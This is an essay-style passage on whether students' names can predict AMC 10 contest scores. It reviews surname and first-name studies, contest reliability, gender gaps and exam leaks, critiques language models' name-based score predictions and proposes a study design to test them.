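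Surnames explain little even though family matters a lot, because a surname identifies a mixture of brothers, cousins, distant relatives and strangers rather than a particular father. Güell and colleagues estimate that the correlation between a father's education and his son's is about 0.6, so the father's education would explain 36% of the variance in the son's. In their model, the correlation between cousins is only 0.6⁴, or 0.13. They point out that a small R² for surnames is therefore compatible with strong inheritance, but the small R² is still what matters for predicting one student's score.

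The figures are higher in other populations. *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Santavirta and Stuhler, 2024) applied the method to historical records from Finland and the United States and extended it to first names. The correlations in the last column are the square roots of the variance explained.

| Men and outcome | Part of the name | Variance explained | Highest possible correlation |
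|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, 2001, education (beyond age and birthplace) | Surname | 3.0% | 0.17 |
| Finland, 1918, occupational status | Surname | 20.5% | 0.45 |
| Finland, 1918, occupational status | First name | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| United States, 1900, income typical of occupation | Surname | 8.3% | 0.29 |
| United States, 1900, income typical of occupation | First name | 3.7% | 0.19 |
| Iowa families, 1940, income typical of occupation | Surname | 17.1% | 0.41 |
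| Iowa families, 1940, income typical of occupation | First name | 1.3% | 0.11 |

The Finnish figures come from veterans of the civil war of 1918, in which a socialist army fought a conservative one. The two armies differed in social class, region and language, which surnames partly reflect. When Santavirta and Stuhler controlled for such factors, the share explained by surnames fell to 14.7%, and first names and surnames together explained 16.9%. The Iowa sample is small, and its figure for first names is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

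A real predictor would do worse than the last column suggests, because it would have to learn the average for each name. The Finnish data has only about two men per surname. The most informative surnames therefore have the fewest other people to learn from, and a language model's training text probably contains very little about most of them.

None of these studies used test scores, and the share for AMC 10 scores could be higher or lower. A review by Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, suggests that it would depend on how long the traits behind the scores last in families. Surnames are good predictors of traits that families keep for many generations, such as where they live, and in the United States they are also related to race. They are poor predictors of traits that fade quickly. If the correlation between parent and child in a trait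 like grit were 0.2, it would drop below 0.01 within three generations, while a correlation of 0.8 would take about twenty to fall that far. A student's own persistence or liking for puzzles probably fades across generations more as grit does, so a surname would probably reveal little about the part of a contest score that comes from them.

### Does the name itself make a difference?

Students named Adèle do better on the baccalauréat than students named Kevin, but Coulmont told Le Monde (2012) that first names have no effect on students' results. In his view, the names with the best results are simply those that teachers and other highly educated parents were choosing 18 years earlier. The newspaper adds that 90.6% of teachers' children get a baccalauréat, compared with 38% of the children of clerical and service workers.

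A name can be related to scores because it reflects the family a child comes from, or because it changes how teachers and others treat the child. Which explanation is right doesn't affect a single prediction, since the correlation is the same either way, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to act on that prediction. To separate the two explanations, researchers compare people who have different names but similar backgrounds.

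Fryer and Levitt studied Black women born in California in 1973 and 1974. They matched each woman's birth certificate with those of the children she later had, which show her circumstances as an adult. In the raw data, women with more distinctively Black names were worse off on every measure. Most of these differences, including the one in years of education, disappeared once the researchers accounted for the circumstances of the woman's birth. The few that remained were tiny. For example, Black residents' income per person differed by about $100 between the zip code of a woman whose name was found only among Black children and that of a woman whose name was equally common among Black and white children.

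The names still gave information about a woman's background. Among Black women of the same age and education in the same zip code, those with exclusively Black names were 10 percentage points more likely to have had a teenage mother than those with names equally common among Black and White children. But the name apparently did not affect how the woman's life turned out.

Figlio (2005), in *Names, Expectations and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, looked at actual test scores and reached a different conclusion. His data cover 55,046 children from 24,298 families in a large Florida school district, and he compared siblings to hold constant what children in a family share. Using birth certificates, he found that certain prefixes and suffixes, apostrophes, and high Scrabble scores are more common in the names of children whose mothers didn't finish high school.

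To illustrate the results, Figlio uses four boys' names. Drew and Dwayne are equally common, but almost all Drews are White and almost all Dwaynes are Black. Damarcus has one of the features associated with less educated mothers, and Da'Quan has two. These are the estimated differences between brothers, in national percentile points:

| Comparison | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dwayne compared with Drew | −0.7 | −0.7 |
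| Damarcus compared with Dwayne | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Da'Quan compared with Damarcus | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The difference between Drew and Dwayne is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the others are. Parents may choose a different kind of name when their circumstances change, for example after a divorce, so Figlio repeated the analysis for siblings with the same father who were born within two years of each other. He found similar differences. The estimates for twins were larger but too imprecise to add much.

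Figlio thinks teachers' expectations are responsible. A Damarcus was 1.9 percentage points less likely to be referred to the gifted program than a brother named Dwayne with the same test scores, but 1.4 points more likely to move up to the next grade. Children who get into gifted programs are normally also the ones who move up, so these opposite differences suggest that the school expected less of Damarcus and was satisfied with less. The gap in reading scores between the two names was 2.0 percentile points in schools with few Black teachers, but close to zero and not significant in schools with many. The pattern was reversed for Asian children. A child with a name like Vivek had higher math scores than a sibling with a name like Alex, and was more likely to be referred to the gifted program when their test scores were the same.

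The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fryer and Levitt measured how distinctively Black a name is, and Figlio found no significant effect of that measure on test scores either. His clearest results are for names associated with poorly educated parents, whatever their race. The studies also measured different outcomes. A loss of one percentile point on a school test could be real but much too small to affect how many years of education a person completes.

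Even if Figlio is right about the cause, such effects add almost nothing to what a name can predict. The three steps from Drew to Da'Quan add up to 2.5 percentile points in math. National percentile ranks have a standard deviation of about 29, so in a class made up half of Drews and half of Da'Quans from otherwise identical families, the name would explain about 0.2% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.04. Nearly all of a name's predictive value must come from what it indicates about the student's background.

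A name is not a very consistent signal of the home a child grew up in. In the Florida birth records, a child whose older sibling had a name with at least one of the features had an 18% chance of having one too, compared with 12% for other younger siblings. Many parents therefore have one child with such a name and one without. A model that used these features would predict different scores for the two children, although they grew up in the same home.

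A student's name can hardly affect the marking of the AMC 10, because the questions are multiple-choice. If names make a difference, it must happen earlier, for example when a teacher decides who gets a place in an advanced class or who hears about the contest. Predicted scores could influence those decisions too. Del Pizzo and colleagues warn that surnames may reinforce inequality if AI systems use them as proxies for skill. If a school picked students for contest training by name-only predictions, students whose names predict high scores would get more practice, and their later results would make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

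## What an actual contest score tells us about ability

If extra training can raise a student's results, an official AMC 10 score reflects more than ability. It is still the obvious standard for checking a predicted score, so it matters what affects the official score.

"Ability" can mean what a student can do now or what the student could learn to do with good teaching. Suppose two students learn equally fast, but one has spent three years in a math circle, where mathematicians work on problems with students, and the other has never seen a contest problem. The student from the math circle will score much higher on a contest. The scores correctly measure current skill, but they are very little help in predicting how the other student would do after three years in the same circle.

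Schools provide little of this preparation. Education Week (2016) reports that most training for advanced contests happens in after-school clubs, summer camps, online classes and math circles. A Carnegie Mellon mathematician told the magazine that participation grows through friends and networks. One sophomore told El Estoque, a student newspaper in Cupertino, California, that they worked up to 15 to 20 hours a week at the height of contest season.

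### How much luck is in one score

Luck also affects a score on a 25-question test. A correct guess is worth 4.5 points more than a blank, and misreading a question can lower the score by 6.

The MAA's *59th Annual Summary of High School Results and Awards* (2008) allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. It gives the share of entrants who correctly answered each question on that year's AMC 12A, the harder contest for students up to grade 12. The shares range from 91% on the easiest question to 3% on the hardest. If a student's chance p of answering each question correctly equals that share, and the questions are independent, the student would average 8.2 correct answers. The standard deviation would be √Σp(1 − p), or 1.9 answers, which is worth 8 to 11 points depending on whether the student leaves the other questions blank or gets them wrong.

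The MAA doesn't seem to publish a reliability coefficient, but scores from students who take both versions of the contest are nearly as useful. *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels* (Ellison and Swanson, 2009) compares the scores of students who took both the AMC 12A and the AMC 12B in 2007, 15 days apart.

| Score on the 12A | Average score on the 12B |
|---|---|
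| 95 to 105 | 103 |
| 115 to 125 | 120 |
| 138 or higher | 131 |

They give a "standard error" of 11 points for each average. That must be the spread of individual scores, since an average over a reasonable number of students would be far more precise. Luck affects both the first and second scores, so 11 points overstates the error in either one. In the classical model, second scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of SEM × √(1 + r), where SEM is the typical error in one score and r is the reliability. If that standard deviation is 11 points and r is between 0.5 and 1, the SEM is 8 to 9 points, close to the estimate from the individual questions.

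The MAA's counts of students at each score imply a standard deviation of about 23 points on the 2008 AMC 10A. If the error on the AMC 10 is also 8 or 9 points, its reliability is between 0.85 and 0.9. Even a perfect measure of current skill would then correlate only at about 0.93 with the score on one day. That is still far above what the surname studies suggest for predictions from names, so if a name-only prediction did badly, luck in the contest would explain little of the poor result.

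Luck matters much more for a student near a cutoff. A student who would average 100 over many contests has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching the 105 needed to qualify for the AIME through the fall 2025 AMC 10A.

Unlike most school tests, the contest is good at telling strong students apart. Students who scored at least 138 on the 12A averaged 131 the second time, which was still at the 99.6th percentile of entrants. Students with a perfect 800 on the math section of the SAT, the college admissions test, averaged 752 when they retook it, around the 97th percentile. Ellison and Swanson also compared AMC 12 and SAT scores for 205 applicants to MIT. Of those with AMC scores in the 90s, 19% got 800 on their first SAT, compared with 65% of those in the 120s. MIT applicants are an unusual group, but the result suggests that the AMC measures a skill that carries over to other tests.

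### Who takes the contest

On the 2008 AMC 10A, students in grade 8 or below averaged 70.5, ninth graders 54.3, and tenth graders 59.9. The youngest group probably scored highest because students that young who volunteer for a high school contest are already very good at math. Only 3,736 entrants were in grade 8 or below, compared with 34,705 in grade 10.

The same can happen with any two groups of entrants, including ethnic groups. If only the most enthusiastic members of a group enter, the group's average contest score will be high, however its other members would have scored.

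State averages have this problem too. The MAA's *2005 AMC 10 A Results for Rhode Island* reports an average of 76.8 for 182 students from eight schools. The MAA's *2005 AMC 10 A Results for Kansas* reports an average of 64.7 for 1,247 students from 52 schools. Kansas has about two and a half times the population of Rhode Island but had almost seven times as many entrants, so it probably reached well beyond its strongest students. Girls in Rhode Island averaged 73.7, higher than the 67.1 for boys in Kansas, although boys averaged higher than girls within each state.

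Students can't sign up on their own. The MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions* page tells them to ask their school or, if it doesn't take part, to look for a college, math circle or learning center that does. According to the MAA's *AMC Registration + Information*, hosts in 2025 paid $55 to $115 to register, plus $30 for every ten students. That is not much money for most schools, but somebody has to know about the contest and volunteer to run it. Science News Explores' *Math + teens + practice = a winning competition* describes an organizer at Salisbury University who contacts teachers and school staff about the AMC 8, the contest for younger students, and finds that typically three out of four have never heard of it. A teacher who hosts the contest told the MAA that some colleagues hesitate because they fear being "exposed" if they can't solve a problem.

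When Ellison and Swanson did their study, about 15% of American high schools offered the AMC 10 and 12, and these were disproportionately strong schools. In Massachusetts, nearly 80% of National Merit semifinalists, who are top scorers in a national scholarship program, went to a school that offered the contest, compared with 50% in Oklahoma.

The group of entrants also changes over time. The 2008 AMC 10A had 68,101 official entrants. The 2025 one had 31,608, according to Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle, which cites the company that handles the MAA's data. The average score was about the same in both years, but the students who took the contest may have been quite different.

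### Boys and girls at the highest scores

Ellison and Swanson studied the gender gap among students too good for ordinary tests to tell apart. Girls made up 43% of the entrants to the 2007 AMC 12. Among students who scored at least 100, there were 4.2 boys for every girl. The ratio was 6.2 to 1 in the top 1% and 12 to 1 in the top 0.1%, and the 36 highest scorers were all boys.

The MAA's counts for the 2008 AMC 10A show a similar but less extreme pattern. (The table leaves out the one in seven entrants who didn't state a gender.)

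| Score on the 2008 AMC 10A | Boys | Girls | Boys per girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 31,578 | 26,832 | 1.2 |
| 117 or higher (qualified for the AIME) | 1,265 | 363 | 3.5 |
| 135 or higher | 272 | 58 | 4.7 |
| 150 | 36 | 6 | 6.0 |

Boys averaged 62.6 and girls 53.4. That difference explains only about 4% of the variance in scores, so a prediction based on gender alone could have a correlation of at most 0.2 with the results. The gap is still large compared with those on tests that nearly everyone takes. It is about 0.4 standard deviations, while Ellison and Swanson cite a gap of 0.06 on state tests in grade 11. The gap may be smaller on state tests partly because they have few hard questions, but much of the contrast could be due to who enters the contest and how they prepare.

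Ellison and Swanson think both who enters the contest and how students prepare affect the gender gap in high scores. Among students with a perfect 800 on the math SAT, there were 2.1 boys for every girl. The ratio was twice as high among students who scored 100 or more on the AMC 12, which they consider a roughly comparable level. If girls at that level were half as likely as boys to enter the contest, that alone would explain the difference. This explanation works less well for the very highest scores. Almost anyone able to score 130 probably learned the skills through contests and is taking this one, so Ellison and Swanson conclude that fewer girls develop those skills. They stress that their data can be explained without any difference in ability between boys and girls in the whole population.

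Boys outnumbered girls among students scoring above 100 on the AMC 12 at 127 of the 131 schools with at least eight such students. But the very best girls come from different schools than the very best boys. Ellison and Swanson looked at the American teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the China Girls' Math Olympiad in 2007 and 2008, and ranked the members' schools by how many other students there had scored above 100. The median member of the girls' team came from a school at the 99.3rd percentile of participating schools, roughly one of the top 20 in the country, while the median boy on the IMO team came from a school at the 93rd percentile. Every member of the girls' team had at least one schoolmate who qualified for the national olympiad, but most members of the IMO team had none.

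It would be odd if nearly all girls with this much talent happened to live near, or get into, a few elite schools, so Ellison and Swanson conclude that many girls at other schools could have done as well with the right teaching and encouragement. Parents of very talented girls may be more likely than parents of talented boys to seek out schools with strong math programs, or the girls may raise the level of their classmates, but Ellison and Swanson doubt that these effects are large enough to explain the pattern. The comparison covers only 13 girls and ten boys, too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between the schools is striking.

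If they are right, the low number of girls at the top of the AMC reflects who gets the chance to train more than who has the ability.

There is much less evidence on ethnicity. The MAA's 2008 summary breaks scores down by gender and grade but not by ethnicity. Ellison and Swanson knew the ethnic makeup of schools but not the ethnicity of individual entrants, and they used it only to test whether the gender gap varied with it, finding no significant effect. They also note that almost all the girls on the China team were Asian American, which they take as a sign that even the elite schools may be overlooking talented girls. There seems to be no published average for, say, Chinese American or Thai American entrants. Any such average would have the same problem as the averages for eighth graders and for Rhode Island.

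### Leaked exams

Since 2023, some scores have also depended on access to stolen questions. Problems from the AMC 12A leaked that November, as Tatler reported. More than 4,500 people have supported a petition to the MAA, *Integrity Issue Concerning Leaked AMC 10/12A 2023 Exam* (2023).

Javeri (2026) reports in the Free Press article *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* that by fall 2025 people were openly offering leaked copies of upcoming exams for sale on the Chinese sites RedNote and WeChat, and on Discord and Reddit. Tatler found prices of $200 to $400 for the solutions to one contest. It also obtained a file with the real AMC 12A problems and solutions, which someone had posted a full day before the contest.

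Between 2005 and 2008, one to 19 students a year got a perfect score on the AMC 12A, out of around 80,000 or 90,000 entrants. In 2025, more than 250 did, out of only 20,438 entrants, Tatler reports from MAA data. Because 1% of the entrants would be just 204 students, the Honor Roll of Distinction, for the top 1%, required a perfect 150.

Nobody outside the MAA knows how many of these students cheated, and some certainly earned their scores. An unusually easy contest could also produce many perfect scores, but it should raise ordinary students' scores too. A student activist who compared the 2018 and 2023 score distributions told El Estoque that the middle had barely changed while the top had grown. This is the pattern to expect if a small number of entrants had the answers. If cheating raises one student in a hundred from 60 to 150, the average rises by only 0.9 points, but the top 1% may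 consist entirely of cheaters.

The effect of leaks on the AMC 10 is harder to see. The 10A's top-1% threshold has risen from 117 in fall 2021, but leaks may not explain the whole rise. According to the MAA's counts, the threshold was about 129 in 2008, when the average score was within two points of the 2021 and 2025 averages. The threshold can evidently differ by a dozen points between contests with similar averages, even when answers aren't for sale online.

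The MAA told Tatler that it had confirmed violations, disqualified students and banned some for life, but it won't disclose how many. Under its rules, a first offense on the AMC 10 can disqualify a student from the rest of the year's contests, and the MAA may delete the student's past scores. For 2025, it set an earlier registration deadline for new sites to allow time to vet them. For the fall 2026 contests, scheduled for November 5 and 13, it lists tighter digital security, a shorter period between releasing the exam and the contest, and further checks on sites and the adults who run them. These measures target the right problem, since Tatler found that some sellers got the exams by registering as contest sites. The number of perfect scores should make it clearer whether the measures worked.

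### If a model's predictions matched the scores

Suppose a language model predicted AMC 10 scores from names with a correlation of 0.8, which is much higher than seems possible. For a year without widespread leaks, this would be good evidence that the model could identify which entrants were better at solving contest problems, but weaker evidence that it could identify who could learn to solve them. The model might have learned which names are common in families that pay for summer camps, or in towns with a math circle. It would then predict a high score for a trained student and a low score for an equally quick student who had never seen a contest problem. Both predictions would be accurate, but treating them as measures of talent would underestimate the second student.

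A comparison with official results would also cover only students who entered. If Ellison and Swanson are correct, some girls could have done very well but never got the chance. A model could be right about every entrant and still be wrong about these girls, and the comparison couldn't detect the mistake because they have no scores.

In years with many leaks, a model might be counted as accurate for predicting who bought the answers. This would most affect predictions for the top few percent of entrants, and GPT-4o mini predicts scores in that range for nearly everyone.

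The MAA told Tatler that it doesn't endorse AMC scores as "sole indicators for assessments of mathematical talent" or for placing and selecting students. If a school shouldn't choose students for an advanced class based only on their real scores, it has even less reason to use a model's guess at those scores.

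## Testing predictions against actual results

Published contest statistics are enough to check whether GPT-4o mini's predicted scores are realistic overall, without recruiting students. The model's five averages for boys' names range from 113.2 to 135.6, which is 56 to 79 points above the fall 2025 contest averages that Pengi reports. Areteem lists the top-5% thresholds for all 14 AMC 10 contests from 2020 to 2025, and none is higher than 112.5, so even the lowest of the model's five averages is above all 14 thresholds.

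The predictions are also too high for older contests. The MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000* gives an average of 64.2 for 106,994 students, 49 points below the lowest prediction.

The five averages can't all be right for ordinary entrants, however much the groups really differ. If groups averaging at least 113 made up more than about half of the 2025 entrants, the overall average would be above 57 even if everyone else scored zero. If everyone else handed in a blank answer sheet, those groups could make up only about a quarter of entrants without pushing the average above 57.

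Llama 3.2 comes closer. Its average predictions for boys' names are 27 to 38 points above the 2025 contest averages, and all are below the 2025 AIME cutoffs.

GPT-4o mini's high predictions may be reasonable if the prompt implies strong students. Someone who wants AMC 10 predictions for a list of names could well be a math team coach, and Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo took some of the names from lists of competition delegates. Students who qualify for the AIME do have scores like these, so this could explain the overall level of the predictions.

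But it makes the differences between the groups harder to explain. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with averages of 62 and 52 and a standard deviation of 23 points, about the spread on the 2008 AMC 10A. Among students who score above 105, the averages are about 114 and 113. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about one because the same cutoff applies to both groups. So if the prompt implies strong students, then unless the groups went through different kinds of selection, the best predictions would be nearly the same for every group, but GPT-4o mini's differ by up to 22 points.

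Anyone with access to the model can test whether the original prompt implied strong students by asking for the average score of all AMC 10 entrants, and then for the score of a randomly chosen entrant with a particular name. If the answers are about 57 and 60, the original prompt did imply strong students. If the model gives the correct contest average but still predicts 125 for the random entrant, it isn't applying the average to the student. If it gives 120 for both, it probably overestimates scores for the whole contest.

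The school-math predictions can't be checked this way because there is no specific test result to compare them with. There would be one if the prompt asked for a percentile on a particular state's grade 8 test in a particular year.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether the predictions rank students correctly, researchers need the actual scores of the students named. No published study appears to have compared predictions with actual scores for the AMC 10 or any other math test.

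A few studies come close to testing this. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting which of two students will score higher on an end-of-course algebra test. The prompt gives each student's state, sex, ethnicity and score on an earlier test, but no name. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) does use names, for simulated students whose answers serve to estimate how difficult real test questions are. In grade 8, the correlation between estimated and real difficulty was 0.51 with both Asian names and Black names. None of the names belongs to an actual student, so the study doesn't test whether a model can predict a student's score from a name.

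The best template is a study of AI systems, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate the share of questions a named system would answer correctly on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. They compared these estimates with the systems' measured accuracy. Given a system's name and five sample questions, Claude picked the more accurate of two systems 81.7% of the time. Adding the system's developer, release date and settings raised this only to 82.0%. In a smaller test of 71 cases, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76, but it fell to 0.28 when the researchers hid the system's identity.

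Results this good are unlikely for students, because an AI system's name often includes a version number or a word like "mini" that may indicate its age or size, and developers publish their systems' results. A study of students could still use the same design, making predictions with the name shown and with it hidden, then comparing both sets with measured results and with simpler ways of guessing.

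### How to run the study

The researchers would recruit students before the contest, with their parents' consent, because students with disappointing scores might not sign up afterward. According to the MAA, the adults who run the contest at each site share the scores with participants, so families could pass the official results on to the researchers. The consent form would have to say that the child's name will go to an AI company, unless the researchers ran an open model on their own computers.

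Any correlation is likely to be small, so a study needs many students to detect it. It needs about 200 students for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the 5% significance level, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. Students at the same school tend to have similar scores, so a sample from just a few schools would have to be larger.

The contest should take place after the model's training cutoff, which is when its training text ends. Shan and colleagues give June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5, so its training text can't contain scores from this November's AMC 10. Researchers would still have to turn off web search. They should also ask students about earlier contests, since the training text may include an award that a tenth grader won in ninth grade.

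Researchers would fix the prompt before anyone sees a score. Each prompt should contain only one name, so that other names can't influence the answer. It should also state the year, the version of the contest and the scale, and say that the student is an ordinary entrant, which deals with the coach problem. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, show how to keep researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the nicest result. They explored their data on 300 of 995 sets of names, locked their hypotheses and analysis plan, and then ran the analysis once on the remaining 695.

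The researchers should run the model several times on each name. If two single answers per name correlate at r across the names, the average of k answers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, averaging ten answers raises the reliability to 0.91. The researchers should also count refusals, because if a model declines to answer more often for some groups' names, those groups will be underrepresented among the remaining students.

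Finally, the test should compare the model with simpler methods. The simplest baseline predicts the previous year's contest average for every student. A stronger one is a regression that learns the average score for each name group from half of the students and predicts scores for the other half. A model that beats the first baseline but only matches the second adds no information about a student beyond the group that the name suggests. In the AI study, the corresponding regression used clues such as version numbers, "mini" or "pro", developer and release date. It ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly, about 7 percentage points lower than Claude with only the name.

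### What each measure would reveal

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between predicted and actual scores, in contest points. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it combines every kind of mistake into one number.

The *R²* of a set of predictions is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and their average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as predicting the average score for every student, and negative for less accurate predictions. For name-only predictions, the highest possible *R²* is the share of the variance in scores that names explain.

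*Rank correlation* is again the Spearman correlation, here between the students' predicted and actual scores. It measures statistical discrimination, meaning how well the predictions order the students, and ignores whether the predicted scores are too high or too low overall.

The *calibration slope* is the slope of the straight line that best predicts actual scores from predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that students whose predictions are 10 points apart score 10 points apart on average. With a slope of 0.5, they score only 5 points apart, so the predictions are too spread out.

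For the *within-group correlation*, the researchers subtract each group's average from its members' predicted and actual scores, and correlate what remains.

The earlier invented contest, in which group A averages 62 and group B 52, shows how much these measures can disagree.

| Predictions | Mean absolute error | R² | Rank correlation | Calibration slope | Within-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
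| 57 for everyone | 12.6 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 62 for A, 52 for B | 12.0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1 | – |
| 135 for A, 113 for B | 67 | −18 | 0.31 | 0.45 | – |
| Half of each student's actual score | 28.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(A dash means that the predictions don't vary, so there is nothing to correlate.)

Predictions of 135 and 113, which resemble GPT-4o mini's highest and lowest averages, rank the students exactly as well as the true group averages do, but they are too high by 67 points on average. Subtracting 67 from each prediction still leaves an R² of −0.04, slightly worse than predicting 57 for everyone, because the predicted gap between the groups is 22 points and the real gap is 10. For two groups of equal size, predicting the overall average for everyone gives an average squared error of s² + d²/4, where s is the standard deviation within each group and d is the real gap. Predictions with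 the correct overall average and a gap of d′ give an error of s² + (d′ − d)²/4. They therefore improve on predicting the overall average only if d′ has the same sign as d and is less than twice as large.

Shan and colleagues also allow for luck in the actual results. Their measure is 1 − Var(e)/(r Var(a)), where e is the error after subtracting the average error, a is the actual accuracy, and r is the reliability of the actual accuracy. By this measure, Claude's estimates explained 50–89% of the true differences between AI systems on seven benchmarks. The same formula would work for AMC 10 scores, but it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low on average, so the mean absolute error would have to be reported with it.

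Of these measures, the within-group correlation is the most useful for judging whether a prediction contains information about an individual. In the AI study, for example, Claude compared pairs of systems released after its training cutoff. It ordered 8 percentage points more pairs correctly than someone who assumed that the newer system was better. But the whole advantage came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems alone, and among the others alone, Claude did no better than the release date, so it had in effect made a group estimate based on the company.

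A within-group correlation near zero would suggest the same for students. A clearly positive correlation would be more interesting but would need a follow-up, because the model might have recognized a prominent family, a finer ethnic group or the student's own published results.

### Whether one line fits every group

Predictions can be good on average and still be consistently too low for one group. The standard check is the Cleary test, named after the psychologist Anne Cleary, who used it on college admission tests in the 1960s. It compares students with the same predicted score to see whether their average actual score is the same in every group.

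For two groups, researchers fit this regression:

actual score = a + b × prediction + c × G + d × G × prediction

G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. If c and d are both close to zero, one line fits both groups. If c is 6 and d is zero, members of the first group score 6 points higher than other students with the same prediction, and a common line would underestimate their scores. If d isn't zero, the lines have different slopes, and the size of the error depends on the prediction.

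*Content vs. Form* (2026) makes a similar comparison for essays, using separate models to predict the scores of students from low and high socioeconomic backgrounds. The models explain 73.5% and 76.4% of the variation in scores, respectively. On average, the model for students from high socioeconomic backgrounds ranks the same essays marginally higher.

The essay models can use many differences between individual students. Name-only predictions may reflect almost none, and then the Cleary test gives odd results. In the invented contest, a model that predicts 57 for everyone fails, because students with the same prediction average 62 in one group and 52 in the other. A model that predicts 135 for group A and 113 for group B passes, because with only two different predictions, one line always fits both group averages exactly. The test would even accept predictions in the wrong order, 113 for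 A and 135 for B, because the line can slope downward.

The test checks a bit more when there are five groups, because five averages need not lie on one line. But if the predictions hardly vary within each group, the estimated slopes within groups will be very imprecise, and the researchers might find no significant difference between lines that really differ. Passing the test would mean that the model's group averages are roughly in proportion to the real ones. It would not show that the model can tell two students in the same group apart, or that using the predictions is fair.

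### When all the students are good

Researchers who recruit through math teams or award lists will get mostly strong students, which lowers the correlation they find between predicted and actual scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height matters a lot in basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

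Suppose predictions correlate at 0.30 with the scores of all entrants, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 57 and a standard deviation of 23. Scores above 105 would have a standard deviation of only about 7.6, and the correlation among students in that range would be about 0.10.

If the researchers know the spread of scores among all entrants, they can estimate the correlation R in the full group:

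R = ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the standard deviation of all entrants' scores divided by the standard deviation in the sample. With r = 0.10 and u = 3, the formula gives about 0.30 again. It assumes that scores and predictions have a linear relationship with the same scatter throughout, which nobody can verify for students outside the sample.

The correction also magnifies errors. With 200 students, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.24. The correction widens this to about −0.12 to 0.60, which includes both useless predictions and predictions better than most surname studies suggest is possible. Recruiting ordinary entrants from the start is much better than correcting afterward.

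No such formula works for students who never entered, because they differ from entrants in more than their scores. *What If I Had Participated?* (2026) tried to estimate how non-participants would have done in the German Physics Olympiad, which required measurements of their skills and traits that a name does not provide. LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, kept only five, including mathematics skills and whether the student had skipped a grade. The mathematics test went beyond what the first round requires, covering partial derivatives and other university material, so high scores may also reflect a willingness to study independently.

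### Remembered results

A model could do well in the study by recalling the students' results from its training text instead of predicting them. The MAA summary for 2008 lists far more students than just the winners, and gives each student's first initial, surname, grade, school and exact score. The American honor roll for the AMC 10 alone takes up more than 20 pages. Newer lists include less information. The MAA's 2025 lists of girls who won awards include only those who gave permission, and give their full names and states or provinces but not their scores. Other sites also collect contest results, such as Random Math's *Search Math Contest Historical Results*, which lets visitors search by a student's name or score.

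A model can achieve a moderate correlation just by recognizing the names of a few top students. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that recognized every student in the top 1% and gave everyone else the same lower score would have a correlation of 0.27 with the actual scores. Recognizing the top 5% would raise it to 0.47. Someone who saw only the correlation might wrongly conclude that the model can judge ability from names, even though it has no information about the other 95% of students. Recognizing names from award lists can also produce a positive correlation within a group, because the lists separate strong students from others in the same group.

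Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 people with very popular Wikipedia articles, and the models recognized 93–99% of them. The same models also falsely recognized 5–20% of invented names, despite an instruction not to guess. An answer that a model recognizes a student's name is therefore weak evidence that it remembers the student.

Language models are worse at recalling details about people who appear rarely in their training text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes models as especially prone to making up information on topics that appear infrequently in that text. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits their ability to reconstruct details about any one of them. A predicted score for a rarely mentioned student would therefore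 be much like a group estimate.

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 458 participants altogether, in which GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy. The model may have guessed rather than recalled them, because a name is a good clue to some personal features, such as gender. A contest score is harder to guess from a name. Most entrants are probably closer in fame to these participants than to celebrities, but a student who has won several national awards may be somewhere in between.

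Invented names can help separate recall from inference. For each public figure, Wang and Song created control names with the same first name, the same surname, a one-letter change, or no connection to the figure except a similar origin and the same gender. They put each name into a short text that didn't mention the person's job, then asked three models what occupation the text stated or implied. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation 17 percentage points more often for the real name than for an invented one. Names that shared only the first name or surname had no such effect. The other two models correctly answered that the text didn't give an occupation.

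In an AMC 10 study, the model would predict a score from each student's real name and from the control names, and the researchers would compare each prediction with that student's actual score. If invented names from the same group give predictions as accurate as the real names do, the model is using the group. If a control with the same surname gives more accurate predictions than the other controls, the surname probably contains information about the family. An advantage that appears only with the exact full name suggests that the model is recalling information about the student. Changing one letter of the name is a less reliable control, since the models connected 66–95% of names changed this way with the public figure.

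Researchers should also match the invented names to the real ones by number of tokens, as well as by ethnicity and gender. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) describes names as "model-specific lexical objects" as well as social signals. One model may process a common name as a single token and split an invented one into four. If its predictions then differ, the splitting could be responsible. Researchers should also check that no invented name belongs to a real award winner.

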